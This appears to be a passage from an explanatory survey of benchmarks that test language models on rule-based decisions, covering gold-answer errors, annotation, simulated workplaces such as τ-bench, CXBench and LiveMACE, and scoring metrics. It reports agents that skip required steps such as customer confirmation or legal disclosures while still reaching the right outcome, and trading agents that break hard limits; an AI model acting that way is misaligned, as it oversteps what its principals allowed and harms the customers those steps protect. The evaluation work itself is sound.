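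The logic program gave no clear advantage on the workplace messages, where the difficulty is judging what a message means. In one message, the writer warns staff that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy, but Granite's reading of it led to the verdict "unsafe". A solver cannot correct this mistake because it happens before the solver receives the facts.

### Fresh cases and fresh thresholds

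A model may have seen a published benchmark and its answers during training, a problem called *contamination*. Researchers can address this by using a generator to create new cases for each round of testing. They can keep the random seed (the number from which the generator starts) private until the test is over, then publish it so that others can recreate the same cases.

Even on new cases, a model might use a figure it has memorised instead of the one in the prompt, since rules such as airline fees and tax brackets are public. Benchmark designers can test for this by changing a threshold in both the program and the prompt. A loan applicant with a score of 700 should get APPROVE when the threshold is 680 and DENY when it is 723. A model that approves both times may be relying on the more familiar number. Chun and Elkins found no such problem with their unusual loan thresholds, but a tax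 return has many more figures that a model could confuse. The changed rules are no longer those of a real institution, so the test is somewhat less realistic.

A model can also practise on the same kind of problem even when the test cases are new. Dou and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on their Prolog programs, leaving out the hard test cases. When it had worked examples, its score on the hard airline problems rose from 16% to as much as 60%. Its score on the hard tax calculations stayed below 10%. A high score after such training may therefore reflect familiarity with one policy more than a general ability to follow rules. Testing the model on a policy that the generator has never used would help distinguish the two.

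### When the program misstates the policy

If a programmer types `>=` instead of `>` in line F1, the gold answer for an applicant with a score of exactly 680 wrongly becomes APPROVE. Rerunning the program will give the same answer, which confirms only that the stored answer came from the program. Xiao and Cai found program errors that affect answers or worked solutions in RuleArena, OpenExempt and DeonticBench. The filter that Dou and colleagues used cannot catch all of them, because two errors in a program can cancel out and leave the final answer correct.

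Errors can also spread when a benchmark gives a model computed values as solved steps. In OpenExempt, GPT-5 scored 0.92 at finding the total value of unprotected property when the prompt listed the applicable state and federal laws. When the prompt instead supplied the result of a later step, the value of each exemption, the score fell to 0.56. Servantez and colleagues suspect that reasoning models are trained to solve problems from start to finish and do worse when they begin partway through. Some of the supplied values conflict with the benchmark's own final answers, which may explain part of the drop. This can't explain all of it, because the score also fell, to 0.59, when the prompt supplied only the list of exemptions for each item.

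Someone who has seen only the written rules can work out the answers again, which is a better check than a rerun. For the loan rules, a second programmer could write a new version of `decide` from the prompt alone. Running both versions on thousands of cases, including those at the thresholds, would expose the mistake at 680.

*StreamDecisionBench* used AI agents to check the answers its program computed. For each of six scenarios, one agent wrote its own program from the public rules, and another worked out the answers moment by moment. Neither saw the original program. Under their default reading of the rules, all 12 agents agreed with every decision in their scenario. Further checks found three ambiguities in the rules, including whether an unreadable barcode scan counts as a scan, that could change the decision at 16 moments. The authors clarified the rules and did not change the gold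 answers.

Such agreement is good evidence, though AI agents may share a misreading with one another or with the original authors. Two scenarios had no such check. GPT-6 Astra later gave the program's answer in 1,438 of 1,440 attempts, which provides some independent support for all eight scenarios. Both exceptions involved the same type of situation, for which the earlier audit had found the program's answer correct.

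A program can compute correct answers only for rules that someone can encode. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that call for judgement, such as exemptions that depend on whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so their results describe the more mechanical part of bankruptcy law. To include those exemptions, a person would first have to decide which items are reasonably necessary.

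## Correct answers from annotators, experts and official records

No program can work out whether a bankrupt person's car is "reasonably necessary", so someone has to supply the correct answer. Benchmarks take their answers from crowd workers, experts, past decisions by officials, and language models whose output people review. These sources differ in how disagreements are settled and in what their answers are evidence of.

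| Source | How disagreements end | What the gold answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | A majority vote, or a second group merges the answers | How careful lay readers understood the text |
| Experts | Discussion, one person's decision, or removal of the question | How a trained reader applies the rules, perhaps using knowledge the prompt lacks |
| Official decisions | The official's decision stands unless someone overturns it | What one authority decided |
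| Reviewed model output | Reviewers accept, correct or reject the draft | That the reviewers found no fault with it |

### Crowd workers and incomplete questions

The crowd-built datasets ShARC and ConditionalQA allow answers that don't fit a choice between APPROVE and DENY. For the earlier loan applicant with a score of 700, a debt ratio of 35% and no W-2, the right reply in ShARC would be a follow-up question asking whether the applicant's reported income matches their W-2 to within 5%. In ConditionalQA, it would be "yes", with the matching income listed as a condition.

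Saeidi and colleagues built ShARC from 948 passages of rules. One annotator wrote a broad question about a passage, such as whether someone has to keep paying National Insurance. Another asked follow-up questions, which a program answered yes or no at random, until the broad question could be answered from the passage. A further annotator then wrote a personal story that fitted some of those answers and replaced them in the finished test item. The gold answer is therefore known before the story is written, and it is correct as long as the story conveys the right facts.

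Two experts checked 100 stories from workers who had passed a qualification test and 100 from workers who had not. On average, they approved 89 of the first set and 38 of the second. At the published rates, the annotation cost about $1,800 in total.

On a sample of 200 passages, three annotators agreed on the type of reply (yes, no or a follow-up question) 72.3% of the time. Saeidi and colleagues also report a human accuracy of 93.9%, but that figure is partly circular because it compares one annotator's answer with a majority vote that includes the same answer. If all three agree 72.3% of the time and two agree the rest of the time, an annotator will match the majority about 91% of the time on average, whether or not the majority is right.

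*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) used one group of people to write questions and another to answer them. UK residents wrote questions about government policies after seeing only a table of contents and the opening of each page. The second group, trained one to one, read the full page and recorded every answer with its conditions. For example, a widow who asks about help with funeral costs qualifies if the funeral is in the UK, but may not qualify if another close relative of her husband is in work.

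A third group then saw all the answers to each question, removed irrelevant evidence and merged the answers. Sun and colleagues found that this improved quality considerably, because the third group had much less to read. But its job was only to remove and merge, so it would not add a condition that everyone in the second group had missed.

The best model of 2021 got 64.9% of the yes-or-no questions right, barely more than the 62.2% it would have got by always answering yes. Researchers still use both datasets. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) uses ShARC, and *KGCaRe* (2026) uses the 285 development questions of ConditionalQA because the test set is not public. *KGCaRe* leaves out the 14 questions that have no answer in the document, so it does not test whether a system can recognise such questions.

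### Experts and corporate charters

For LegalBench, Guha and colleagues asked legal professionals to contribute tasks and checked each submission for legal correctness. They mostly avoided disagreement by including only questions with objectively correct answers and leaving out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model handles contested cases.

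LegalBench also has written guides for grading explanations. In one task, the prompt includes the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods and the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. In one example, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike. A reply that restates the rule and correctly picks the Code contains no error, but it gets credit for analysis only if it also points out that a bike is a good.

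*CHANCERY* (Irwin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if a proposed corporate action is consistent with a company's charter, the document that sets out how the company is governed. The benchmark has 502 yes-or-no questions about 79 real charters. The team used GPT-4o to help invent the proposals, and a team member then decided each answer and wrote a paragraph to justify it. The team reports no discrepancies between members' decisions, but this is weak reassurance if only one person answered each question, because discrepancies had little chance to appear.

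Some of the questions also go beyond the charter. In one, a shareholder with 20% of Southwest Airlines wants to introduce cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on one board candidate, and the question is whether the proposal is "likely to succeed". The gold answer is no, because the charter bans cumulative voting and 80% of shareholders would have to approve a change. That answer depends on a prediction of how shareholders would vote, since the charter permits the change if enough of them approve it. In another case, about severance pay at Red Robin, the gold answer relies on Delaware law, and the paper's commentary seems to reach the opposite conclusion.

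GPT-4o scored 75.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64.5% and DeepSeek-R1 58.6%, while the best agent (a model that works in several steps with tools) reached 78.1%. All of these models are now old. When the prompt did not require a bare yes or no, GPT-4o's score fell to 29.1%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of its replies were probably unscorable rather than legally wrong.

Irwin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.3% on questions that need one step of reasoning and 58.1% on those that need several. Its overall score was 58.6%, so only about 15 of the 502 questions can be single-step, which is too few to support much of a comparison.

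### What a past decision proves

Official records are the most authoritative source of correct answers for some questions. One LegalBench task gives the model the text of a Canadian tax court decision and asks who won. The court's decision determines the correct answer because the question is about what the court decided.

The same record would be much weaker evidence of the correct answer if the outcome were deleted and the model had to apply tax law to the remaining facts. The taxpayer may have lost because of a missing receipt that the summary doesn't mention, an argument a lawyer overlooked, or a mistake by the judge. The immigration appeals in DeonticBench have this weakness.

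The outcome can also depend heavily on who decides. In the car accident experiment, federal judges were divided under South Dakota's standard. If one of them had decided the case in real life, the official record would contain a single confident decision and no sign that colleagues would have decided the other way.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,521 test items built from Chinese environmental enforcement files. Its 14 tasks range from screening a citizen's complaint to choosing a penalty. For the penalty tasks, the team took the facts and the outcome from real penalty decisions and used the outcome as the correct answer. Reviewers then checked the items by hand.

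In one item, the model must decide whether an authority should punish a water treatment plant whose discharge has a chemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic pollution) of 31 mg/L, when its permit allows 30. The plant clearly broke the limit, but the published prompt contains no law on whether to punish it, only an instruction to discuss factors such as how slight the violation was and whether a penalty would be proportionate. An official record can establish what this authority did, but another authority could reasonably have done the opposite.

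One word in a rule can determine whether an official record is a safe gold answer. Another item concerns a group that dumped wastewater in an abandoned fishpond and later cleaned it up. Under the original rule, the authority "may" decide not to punish a first violation that does minor harm and is corrected in time. A fine and no fine are both lawful, so the record shows only which option the authority chose. Yang and colleagues also test models on an altered rule, under which the authority "shall" punish such a violation, but more lightly. This rule settles whether to punish without the record.

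The five leading models in the study did much better at some tasks than at others:

| Task | Range of scores, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of penalty | 82.8 to 89.4 |
| Apply an original rule and an altered one | 69.9 to 77.6 |
| Extract evidence from several documents | 66.5 to 97.3 |
| Decide whether to punish | 50.8 to 67.8 |
| Combine evidence into a statement of facts | 23.6 to 49.5 |
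| Find contradictory evidence | 22.5 to 29.1 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models find discretion harder than classification. That may be so, but models would also score poorly on the decision to punish if some of the gold answers were choices by officials that can't be derived from the prompt. The scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

The scoring makes this problem worse. In the two tasks about penalties, a program first compares the tested model's decision with the gold answer, and a grading model assesses the reasoning only if the two match. A careful argument for leniency therefore gets no credit if the official imposed a fine. Other tasks give credit for the steps of an investigation. To pass the extraction task, a model must find at least 80% of the listed evidence and attribute it to the right documents.

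The contradiction task is stricter because the model must list exactly the valid and the contradictory items, and explain each conflict. One mistake in a file of eight items is a fail, which probably accounts for some of the low scores. GPT-5.5 wrote the contradictory evidence for this task, subject to human review, but it scored 26.4, so this gave it no obvious advantage.

### Models as authors

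Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, let models do most of the writing. They began with 200 simple if-then rules drawn from government reports, how-to articles, contracts and book summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made each rule more complicated over five rounds. The last round produced four versions of every rule:

- one with an exception
- one with a conflicting rule that takes priority
- one with a requirement that nothing may override
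- one with a milder change, such as an extra condition

The result is 200 groups of four rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote 96 scenarios, along with the reference reasoning and a scoring guide. Each scenario needs five rules from different groups. Other model calls criticised the drafts, usually for five rounds, and people inspected the scenarios that passed.

Yu and colleagues tested 11 models, which had to find the five relevant rules among 200. GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same kind of source, with 53.8 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with mixed sources, at 50.3. The researchers switched off reasoning modes where they could, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

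Models had the most trouble with exceptions. They handled 34.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.7% of the conflicts and 40.6% of the requirements that nothing may override. In one scenario, unpaid fees accrue interest unless the parties have a written forbearance agreement, in which the creditor agrees to hold off. The file contains only an email promising to draft one. A model noticed that there was no agreement but wrongly concluded that no interest was due. The average score also fell as chains of rules got longer, from 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps to 31.2 when it had four.

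Yu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the reference answers, scored only 34.7 with rules from one source and 28.4 with mixed sources. This could happen because the author of a scenario starts with a plan of which rules apply, while a test-taker has to work that out. But we would also expect low scores if some reference answers were wrong, or if some scenarios allowed a line of reasoning that the scoring guide does not cover.

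In the study's human audit, annotators regraded 48 answers from each of five models without seeing the automatic scores. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores was between 0.76 and 0.84, which is good evidence that the automatic grader applies the scoring guide much as people do. However, the audit does not show that the reference answers are correct, because the annotators used the same guide and a mistake in it would distort both sets of scores. To test the reference answers, people would have to work out the answers from the scenario and the rules alone.

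### Two readers who cannot see the answer

The applicant described earlier reports an income of $105,200, but the W-2 shows $100,000. If a reviewer sees a draft answer of APPROVE with the note "mismatch 4.9%, within the 5% limit", they will probably check the division, find it correct and accept the draft. But two people who see only the prompt could reach different answers. One might measure the 5% against the reported income and approve, while the other measures it against the W-2 figure and denies. Their disagreement would show that the rule doesn't specify which figure to use, which checking the arithmetic would not reveal.

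A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Two readers receive exactly what the model will receive, with no draft, gold answer or explanation of what the author intended.
2. Each writes down a decision, the rules and facts behind it, and whether the text allows any other decision.
3. Someone records how often they agree before they talk to each other.
4. A third person, the adjudicator, examines every disagreement and decides whether it comes from a slip or from a gap in the rules.
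5. If a reader slipped, the adjudicator corrects the answer. If the rules have a gap, the author rewrites them and two new readers try the case.

Both readings in the income case are reasonable, so the adjudicator should not simply choose one. Comparing the readers' reasons also helps, even when their decisions match. If one reader denies a grade appeal because a letter is inadequate and the other because the student attached no coursework, the decision can stand, but the list of acceptable reasons needs revising.

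A rough calculation shows the advantage of having two independent readers and an adjudicator over having one reviewer check a draft. If each reader gets 10% of two-way decisions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the adjudicator gets 10% of the disputed cases wrong, that adds 1.8%, so 2.8% of the final answers are wrong. A single reviewer checking a draft that is wrong in 10% of cases would have to correct 72% of the errors, without changing any correct answers, to do as well.

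None of the benchmarks in this section compared the two methods, so we don't know what share of errors reviewers would catch if they could see the draft. The calculation also depends on the readers making different mistakes. Authors who share an unwritten assumption, as Chun and Elkins seem to have done about the failed upload, will make the same mistakes. Readers from outside the project are less likely to share that assumption.

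Having two lawyers read each case is expensive. A team with thousands of existing labels could start with a random sample and check more only if the readers often contradict the stored answers. Official decisions can serve as a further opinion. If two readers independently reach the official's decision from the supplied rules, the record supports their answer. If they both reach a different one, the official may have known something that is missing from the file, and the case should stay out of the benchmark until someone finds out whether that happened.

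### Who should write and hold the tests

Even a careful procedure can go wrong if the people running it have a stake in the scores. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, examine who could produce public tests of legal AI. They conclude that no single kind of institution has the resources, expertise and incentives to do it well:

| Institution | Main strength | Main weakness |
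|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Money and technical skill | They gain from easy or narrow tests |
| Law firms that buy it | Knowledge of real use | They compete, so they prefer to keep results private |
| Universities | Rigorous methods and independence | Little money, and little access to real cases |
| Public bodies | A duty to the public | Too few technical staff |

An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up in 33% of queries. The company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Without the company's test questions, outsiders can't tell whether the gap comes from easier cases or something else.

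Guha and colleagues recommend different approaches for different budgets. A well-funded independent body could run everything itself, as the US standards agency NIST has done for face recognition since 1994, testing companies' systems on private data. With about a tenth of the money, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would set the procedures, and law firms would fund the work and supply lawyers to write and grade the cases. For a tenth of the consortium's budget, Guha and colleagues recommend small grants to test tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

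For loan decisions, a similar division of work would have underwriters write the cases, outside readers derive the answers, and an organization that doesn't sell models keep the test set. The underwriters would know which documents actually arrive in a loan file, and the outside readers would notice when a rule depends on something only underwriters know.

Keeping the cases private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding wrong gold answers. Guha and colleagues point out that public benchmarks have improved because researchers found their errors. They mention partial release, such as publishing some tasks or a small representative sample. A test of rule-based decisions could go further by publishing all its rules, its annotation procedure and how often its annotators disagreed, then releasing each set of cases once it is no longer in use.

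Benchmark maintainers also have to keep the answers up to date. Guha and colleagues cite eviction law, which can differ between counties and change from year to year, so an answer that is correct in one county or year may be wrong in another. A benchmark that supplies its own rules avoids part of this problem, because the gold answer depends only on the text in the prompt. But that answer can still fall out of step with current practice. If a lender lowers its minimum credit score from 680 to 660, DENY is still the right answer to the old prompt for a homeowner with a score of 672, but not under the lender's new rule.

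## Simulated workplaces where the model must act on the rules

In the mortgage scenario, someone has already collected the facts, and the model's work ends when it returns DENY. An underwriter would also have to get the homeowner's permission for a credit check, look up the score of 672, record the denial and explain it. Some benchmarks test this wider job by placing an agent in a simulated workplace with a policy, a database and tools, usually with another model playing the customer.

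In a simulated workplace, the gold answer is a required end state of the database, such as an application marked as denied. A benchmark may add *process rules* about the order of steps and who has the authority to take them, for example that a credit check must come after the homeowner gives permission. A fully correct run reaches the required end state without breaking a process rule.

### A return request from first message to grade

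Several later benchmarks build on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Its agent works for an online shop or an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see.

In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Under the shop's policy, a good run goes like this:

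1. Davis makes both requests.
2. The agent asks for her email address, or her name and zip code, and finds her account. The policy requires this even if she has already given her user ID.
3. The agent reads the order, checks that its status is "delivered", and looks up the prices of other beds and chairs.
4. The agent works out that it cannot do both. A return changes the order's status to "return requested", and the policy allows exchanges only for orders marked "delivered".
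5. The agent tells Davis that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return.
6. The agent lists the details of the return and waits for an explicit yes.
7. The agent calls the return tool, which updates the database.
8. Davis ends the conversation. A program compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

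The score is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the messages contain the required information. Otherwise it is 0. The conversation can take any course, because the program checks only these two conditions.

This works only if the policy and the customer's wishes allow a single outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved.

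### A right result reached the wrong way

If the agent skips step 6, which protects customers, and returns the bottle without waiting for a yes, the run still gets full marks because the database and the two amounts are correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If another agent follows every step but adds up the prices wrongly, so that Davis agrees to the exchange, the run scores zero even though the agent's only mistake was in arithmetic.

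Two benchmarks from 2026 score the process separately. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, test customer service in regulated industries, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, test simulated trading at live market prices. The three benchmarks treat the two kinds of error differently:

| Benchmark | Right result, forbidden step | Proper steps, wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Full marks, if the step leaves no trace in the database | Zero |
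| CXBench | Outcome passes, process fails, so the run fails overall | Outcome fails, process passes, so the run fails overall |
| LiveMACE | The profit counts towards the return, but the round fails the hard-rule check | The loss counts towards the return, but the round keeps its marks for following rules |

SOP-Bench, which Nandi and colleagues released in 2025, also focuses on procedures. According to Yu and colleagues, domain experts wrote its industrial procedures and people checked the AI-generated parts, but the benchmark does not explicitly assess whether an agent followed the procedure. SOPBench, from a different team, does assess this, checking the final database, whether each action was permitted, and whether the procedure was complete.

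### Newer versions of τ-bench

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In June 2025, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a second version in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% on this version's telecom tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

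The third version, from March 2026, is harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its new banking tasks, whose rules are scattered across 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent can discover some of its tools only by reading the documents. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

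GPT-5.2 had the highest score in the original tests, 25.5%, and no model solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the necessary documents, the best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, was 39.7%. Newer models have roughly doubled the top score from the original tests. Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

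### Disclosures and other process rules

CXBench has 120 tasks, divided equally between banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one banking task, a customer reports that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from their account. The bank requires customers to confirm such reports in writing. Under the US rule Regulation E, it must tell the customer this, and where to send the confirmation, when they make the report. An agent that files the dispute perfectly but doesn't tell the customer has skipped a step the law requires, and the filed dispute is the same whether or not the agent told them.

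Yu and colleagues wrote 53 rule cards from regulatory texts, each linking an obligation to the evidence that would show whether the agent met it. A program enforces 53 hard rules, such as those on the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. A language model judges what a program can't easily check, such as whether a disclosure was adequate or a promise misleading. An agent that fails one check of either type fails the whole process.

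Seven models produced 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 of them, but only 116 of those also passed the process checks. The paper calls the other 466, or 80% of the runs with a right outcome, false-passes. The reverse error was rare, at least for GPT-5.4. Of its 120 runs, 26 passed the process checks, and 25 of those also had the right outcome.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the judge, because only the judge rejected 329 of the false-passes. If only the programmed rules counted, 137 of the 582 runs (24%) would fail. Some evidence suggests that the judge is not too harsh. A software engineer reviewed 120 runs, agreed with 83 of the 87 process failures the judge reported, and found 10 more that it had missed. But the team had used the same runs to refine the judge, and a compliance lawyer might have read the requirements differently.

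Some of the failures may also be weak evidence of whether an agent would obey a rule it knew, because the agents received policy instructions but not the full grading specification. One insurance rule requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. The rule comes from an institution's workflow, not from the cited regulations, and agents broke it in 47 of the false-passes. Unless the instructions made that order clear, these agents had to guess it, just as a model might have to guess whether a system log counts as external verification.

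A further experiment shows how much a badly matched process rule can lower scores. Normally the agent only drafts an action, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit actions itself, the share of runs that passed both outcome and process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of this drop occurred because the grader still applied a ban on direct submission that made sense only in the normal set-up. Without the checks on submission, the share was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

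### Hard limits and soft preferences

LiveMACE gives the agent a hierarchy of rules instead of a correct end state, because nobody knows in advance which trades will make money. Hard rules cap things like borrowing, order size and the share of the account in one asset. Six soft rules express the client's preferences, such as keeping 5% to 15% of the account in cash. The agent may trade off soft rules against each other or against profit, but it must never break a hard rule.

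The agent trades every four hours with pretend money. A round passes the hard-rule check only if the agent satisfies every hard rule that applies. For soft rules, a program calculates the share that each trade satisfies and averages the results. The combined score is

rule satisfaction = hard-rule pass rate × soft-rule share.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models for 30 days in April and May 2026. Their paper reports the pass rate and the combined score, from which the soft-rule share follows by division:

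| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Soft-rule share | Combined score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 98% | 0.872 | +3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 97% | 0.847 | +5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 90% | 0.751 | +3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 93% | 0.634 | +5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | nearly 100% | 0.612 | +4.4% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, although GPT-5.4 broke a hard rule in about a third of its rounds and DeepSeek in about an eighth. The returns alone don't show this difference. The combined score also penalizes breaches rather lightly, since GPT-5.4 still gets 0.634. A bank that can't tolerate any breach of a hard limit should look only at the pass rate.

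The soft-rule share leaves out rounds without a trade, so it doesn't capture violations of the preference against sitting out two or more rounds in a row. GPT-5.4 went against this preference 46 times per 100 decisions and still had a soft-rule share of 93%.

Many of the hard-rule failures were closer to miscalculation than to disregard for the rules. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max most often broke the 15% limit on a single asset. Their records show that they usually recognized the limit but miscalculated the combined effect of their existing holdings, the new order and the change in price.

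### Finding out which part failed

Unlike a single prompt, a simulated workplace can test whether an agent asks for a loan applicant's missing W-2 instead of guessing, and whether it waits for permission before doing something irreversible. But a wrong result has more possible causes. If an agent wrongly approves the homeowner with a score of 672, it may have misread the threshold, opened another applicant's file, or relied on a wrong figure from the simulated customer.

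Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop tasks by hand. Four failures came from mistakes in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, about 20 involved wrong details or information, nine a wrong decision under the policy, and seven an unfinished request. So fewer than a quarter of the 40 failures were mainly about rules. In one of these, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, and the agent exchanged one item first, although the policy allows only one exchange per order. The customer had agreed to this without knowing the rule, as a real customer might.

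Removing the policy altogether lowered GPT-4o's score only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. Common sense was evidently enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o could solve, so a high score there was weak evidence of rule-following. Any workplace benchmark could easily include this check.

According to Sierra, the voice version of the benchmark uses the same 278 tasks, policies, tools and grading program as the text version. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports 85% for a text agent, 31% to 51% for voice agents with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. The rules can't explain this gap because they didn't change. Speech may not explain all of it either, because the voice agents use different models.

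Sometimes the simulator causes the error. In a LiveMACE run that tested tool use, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and then checked its account, which still showed the old holdings because the data lagged. It assumed the trade had not gone through and repeated it several times. Without the full record, this would have looked like reckless trading, but Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to the platform and discarded the run.

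Benchmark designers can narrow down the cause of a failure by running the same case in stages. For the mortgage, the first version would give the model all the facts in one prompt, the second would make it look them up with tools, and the third would add a customer who has to supply some of them. A model that correctly denies the loan in the first version but approves it in the second probably has trouble using the tools rather than applying the threshold.

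Simulated workplaces also have more complete and consistent rules than real ones. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) has agents build a customer service agent for a client. Its designers report that they put every policy fact in a document or in the simulated client's knowledge, and checked that the documents agree with each other. In a real company, the rules may be unwritten or contradictory, and employees have to notice when they are.

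### Suitability for public offices

A public office that wants to use agents would look for a benchmark that resembles its own work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, analysed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with the help of a language model, whose work experts validated. They derived six criteria from research on public administration:

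- The benchmark consists of meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do.
- The tasks are realistic, both individually and as a sample of the whole job.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or are subject to the same requirements.
- The results include a standard measure of performance, such as accuracy.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness between groups of people.

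No benchmark met all six criteria. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the range of measures reported. Rystrøm and colleagues set this demanding standard without considering whether it would be feasible to build a benchmark that met it. Many of the papers were not meant for public offices, so the result is more a warning to officials who might rely on one of these benchmarks than a criticism of each benchmark.

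The six criteria may be too lenient in one respect, since a benchmark could meet all of them without checking that the agent followed the legally required steps. In CXBench's government benefits tasks, 84% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 4% also passed the process checks.

CXBench could in turn apply the fairness criterion by submitting the same benefits request for customers who differ only in age, sex or ethnicity, then comparing the decisions and the disclosures. An agent might award everyone the correct amount but tell only some of them about their right to appeal.

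## Scoring the decision, the cited rules and the stated reasons

The simplest score for a rule-based decision is *exact match*, the share of responses whose decision matches the gold answer. It counts all mistakes equally and doesn't measure the reasons behind a decision.

### Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials

Exact match also rewards a model for guessing the more common answer. Six of the nine scenarios by Chun and Elkins have DENY or WAIT as the gold answer, so a model that refuses everyone scores 67%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging a model's accuracy on the scenarios with a favourable gold answer and its accuracy on those with an unfavourable one. The model that refuses everyone gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would average.

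Suppose two models decide each of the nine scenarios 20 times. The correct decision is favourable in 60 of these runs and unfavourable in 120. Both models make 18 mistakes:

| | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful denials | Exact match | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 18 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 90% | 92.5% |
| Strict model | 0 of 120 | 18 of 60 | 90% | 85% |

Balanced accuracy favours the lenient model only because the benchmark has half as many favourable scenarios as unfavourable ones, so a mistake on a favourable one counts twice as much. This weighting does not depend on how much harm each mistake does.

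An institution can choose its own weights. Let *q* be the share of its applicants who qualify, *A* the rate of wrongful approvals among those who don't, and *D* the rate of wrongful denials among those who do. If the two mistakes cost *c*₁ and *c*₂, the expected cost per application is

(1 − *q*) × *A* × *c*₁ + *q* × *D* × *c*₂.

Suppose a lender thinks a wrongful approval is five times as bad as a wrongful denial. If a third of applicants qualify, as in the benchmark, the lenient model does as much harm per application as 0.50 wrongful denials, and the strict one as much as 0.10. If 80% qualify, the figures are 0.15 and 0.24, so the lenient model does less harm. Which model is better depends on figures that no benchmark contains, so benchmark reports should give both error rates and let readers apply their own weights. In triage, the worse mistake is usually to make a patient with low blood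 oxygen wait. A lender's weights may also leave out most of the harm of a wrongful denial, because the applicant bears it.

### Responses without a usable decision

Suppose a benchmark sends a model 100 cases and gets 80 valid responses, 72 of them correct. The model is correct on 90% of valid responses and 72% of all cases. Both figures are worth reporting, because the 90% alone could overstate the performance of a model that tends to stop before finishing difficult cases, which are then left out of the calculation.

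The same choice affects published results. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adopt a false scientific rule from examples in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer in 49.57% of its replies and the answer implied by the false rule in 40.43%. The other 10% matched neither. The paper's main score excludes these replies, which raises it from 49.57% to 55.08%. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how often a model prefers the true rule to the false one, but a decision benchmark should always count a well-formed wrong answer as an error.

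*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on maths problems, sorts responses into four groups: correct answers, wrong answers, output in which the program finds no answer, and requests that time out or crash. It counts the last two groups as incorrect but reports them separately. Separate reporting is useful because a timeout may be the provider's fault, and the researchers can resend the request. This is fair as long as the decision to resend never depends on whether the answer was right.

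Chun and Elkins report a "role-adherence failure rate", which is the share of planned replies that were malformed or lost to technical errors. In their main experiment it was 4.1% (716 of 17,280). Despite its name, the rate doesn't measure whether a model followed the rules of its role, so a model that approved everyone in valid JSON would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the reply format. In one experiment it was 6.0% when the models had to return JSON and 0% when they could answer in prose.

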